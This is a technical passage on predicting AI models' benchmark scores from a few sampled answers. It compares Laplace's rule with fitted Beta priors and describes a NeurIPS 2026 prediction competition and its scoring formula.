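A forecast with an average error of almost 15 points is too imprecise to settle most questions about whether a new model will reach a pass mark, but it can serve as a prior. For a forecast of 50%, a Beta prior with a mean error of 14.8 points has a concentration of about 7. The forecast from a description therefore provides about as much information as seven answers from the new model, and a tester who can collect 50 answers hardly needs it. Park and colleagues propose a more modest use: predicting which of several planned evaluations would be harder before anyone builds them. GPT-5 was much better at such comparisons than at predicting exact scores.

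*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. Language models proposed changes to machine-learning programs for eight tasks, and five models then predicted each program's score after the change. For 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, got the direction right 69% of the time and had an R² of 0.13.

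Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the true change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster would show this pattern, because a best guess about something uncertain varies less than the thing itself. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, the slope of predicted against actual changes should equal R². For Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61, higher than its R² of 0.49, so a predicted gain of 1 unit went with an average actual gain of about 0.8 (0.49/0.61). The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.8 for all five models, so someone who relies on their forecasts should shrink them.

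### The first answers on the evaluation itself

The most direct evidence about a score is a sample of the new model's answers on the same evaluation. Earlier models' results can make that sample more informative by showing which items are hard. Suppose half the items in an evaluation are easy for earlier models and half are hard, and a tester's random sample of ten contains seven easy items and three hard ones. The new model solves six of the easy items and one of the hard ones, which is 70% overall. Weighting the two groups equally, to match the full evaluation, lowers the estimate to (86% + 33%)/2, or about 60%.

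*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by grouping items that the earlier models answered in exactly the same way. The prior for a group is the earlier models' average score on it. Groups with similar results get strongly correlated priors, so each new answer also shifts the forecast for similar items. The program can choose the item that would most reduce its uncertainty next, and it stops once the estimate is stable and its 95% interval is narrow enough.

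Researchers disagree about whether such methods work for a model that is better than all the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the plain average of a random sample was hard to beat for such models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested this by taking the ten best models as targets, dropping the next 20%, and learning only from the weaker models that remained. BayesAME had lower errors than the plain average and nearly all the other methods they tried. Its advantage grew with the number of earlier models. When there are few, many items have identical results, and BayesAME goes back to choosing items at random. The evidence comes from seven evaluations and mostly from public leaderboards of open models, so Zhang and colleagues' doubts may still apply to a model that is far ahead of the rest.

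A tester can also use a few runs to forecast many. A model that solves an item on 90% of its runs has a 59% chance of succeeding on all of the first five. If it does, a tester who takes its success rate to be 100% would be certain of 60 more successes in a row, although the true chance is 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.2%. Laplace's rule gives 6/66, or 9%, which is still too high but much closer.

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) improve on this by fitting one Beta prior, or a mixture of several, to all the items together. From five runs per item, they estimated how often a model would succeed on all of 60 runs, and how often it would succeed at least once as the number of runs grew to 60. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 when they used each item's observed success rate. On sets of 30 mathematics problems, the errors were 4.8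 and 12.9 points. Direct counting was more accurate once testers had as many runs as the forecast covered.

### A competition in predicting answers

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026 tests how well programs can forecast from a few answers. Stanford AIMS gives each program a description of an AI system and the text of an item. The program, which cannot run the system, returns the probability that the system answers correctly. The items come from evaluations that AIMS keeps private, so teams can't train on them.

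For each pairing of a system with an evaluation, AIMS splits the items into two halves. The program may see up to 31 of the system's answers from the first half, and AIMS scores its forecasts on the second. It forecasts the same items six times, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers. If B₃ is the Brier score after three answers, and so on, the final score is

0.1B₀ + 0.2(B₁ + B₃ + B₇ + B₁₅) + 0.1B₃₁

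This is the area under the learning curve when the six stages are evenly spaced, as they are on the scale log₂(n + 1). Lower scores are better. Going from no answers to one counts as much as going from 15 to 31, so programs that learn quickly score better. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives 20 November 2026 as the deadline for code. The organisers also grade each team's code and report as part of the final assessment.

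### Laplace's rule against a fitted prior

One entry is a direct test of Laplace's rule on real AI results. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, ignored the text of the items and gave every item in a pairing the same probability of a correct answer:

(2m + s)/(2 + n)

Here n is the number of answers seen, s is the number that were correct, and m is a starting estimate. This is a Beta rule with a concentration of 2, and it becomes Laplace's rule when m = 0.5.

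Ergun and colleagues estimated m from 17.7 million public answers. They calculated each system's success rate on each evaluation, then averaged these rates, giving each evaluation equal weight. This gave 301 named models their own starting estimates, and every other model got the overall average of 0.507.

They then compared settings on a public development panel of 79 pairings from 42 evaluations. They drew the revealed answers at random eight times and used the same draws for every setting.

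| Starting estimate | Concentration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.5 | 0.2082 |
| Fitted | 1 | 0.2024 |
| Fitted | 2 | 0.2003 |
| Fitted | 8 | 0.2094 |
| Fitted | 32 | 0.2288 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2420 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.2173 |
| 50% (Laplace's rule) | 2 | 0.1996 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.2111 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.2320 |

Laplace's rule did slightly better than the prior fitted to millions of answers, but the gap of 0.0007 is too small to matter. The comparison was also not a demanding test of fitting. To keep it fair, Ergun and colleagues left out all data related to the evaluation being predicted, and for 46 of the 79 pairings they had to use the overall average, which is almost exactly Laplace's 50%. Where the fitted estimates did differ from 50%, they don't seem to have helped. Before any answers were seen, they scored 0.2531, slightly worse than the 0.25 for predicting 50% every time.

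The concentration mattered much more. At 32, the prior still has about half the weight after 31 answers, so the forecast can't move far even when the answers clearly contradict it. A poor starting estimate also made forecasts worse, but only early on. After 31 answers, the Brier scores for starting estimates from 10% to 90% all lay between 0.1742 and 0.1751.

We can work out why Laplace's rule did so well. Suppose the success rates of the pairings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the rule assumes. Even a forecaster who knew each rate p exactly would have an expected Brier score of 1/6, the average of p(1 − p). Having to estimate p from n answers adds 1/(6(n + 2)), which brings the expected score to (n + 3)/(6(n + 2)). We can compare this with the score Ergun and colleagues measured for their fitted prior.

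| Answers seen | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if rates are evenly spread | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.172 |
| Measured | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.200 | 0.187 | 0.178 | 0.174 |

The two rows nearly match, so the success rates on this panel were probably spread quite evenly. Park and colleagues' data also suggest an even spread, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o's scores in 2025 were on average 23.0 points from their mean, compared with 25 for evenly spread scores. The uniform prior is therefore a fair summary of experience for an unfamiliar evaluation and an unfamiliar system, as Edgeworth and Pearson had argued for other subjects.

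The same calculation shows that the rule's expected score can't fall below 1/6, or 0.167, however many answers it is given, because it treats all items in an evaluation alike. A better program would have to distinguish easy items from hard ones. AIMS provides the text of each item and reveals answers from other systems, but Ergun and colleagues use neither.

Ergun and colleagues report that their entry scored 0.1885 in its one run on AIMS's hidden data. That is 24.6% below the score for always predicting 50%, but a single run on a sample of pairings doesn't show how much the score would vary. They acknowledge that they repeatedly inspected the development panel and tuned their method on it, which makes the advantage of a concentration of 2 over 1 or 8 less certain. This is less of a worry for the result about Laplace's rule, since tuning should have favoured the fitted prior they submitted.

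The trials in this test are items, so its result doesn't carry over directly to a record of models. The revealed answers were a random sample of the items, which made exchangeability a reasonable assumption. Developers don't release models in random order, so a rule that adapts quickly to 31 random answers could predict badly after 31 successive releases. The even spread may not hold for models either, especially on an evaluation built to be very hard.
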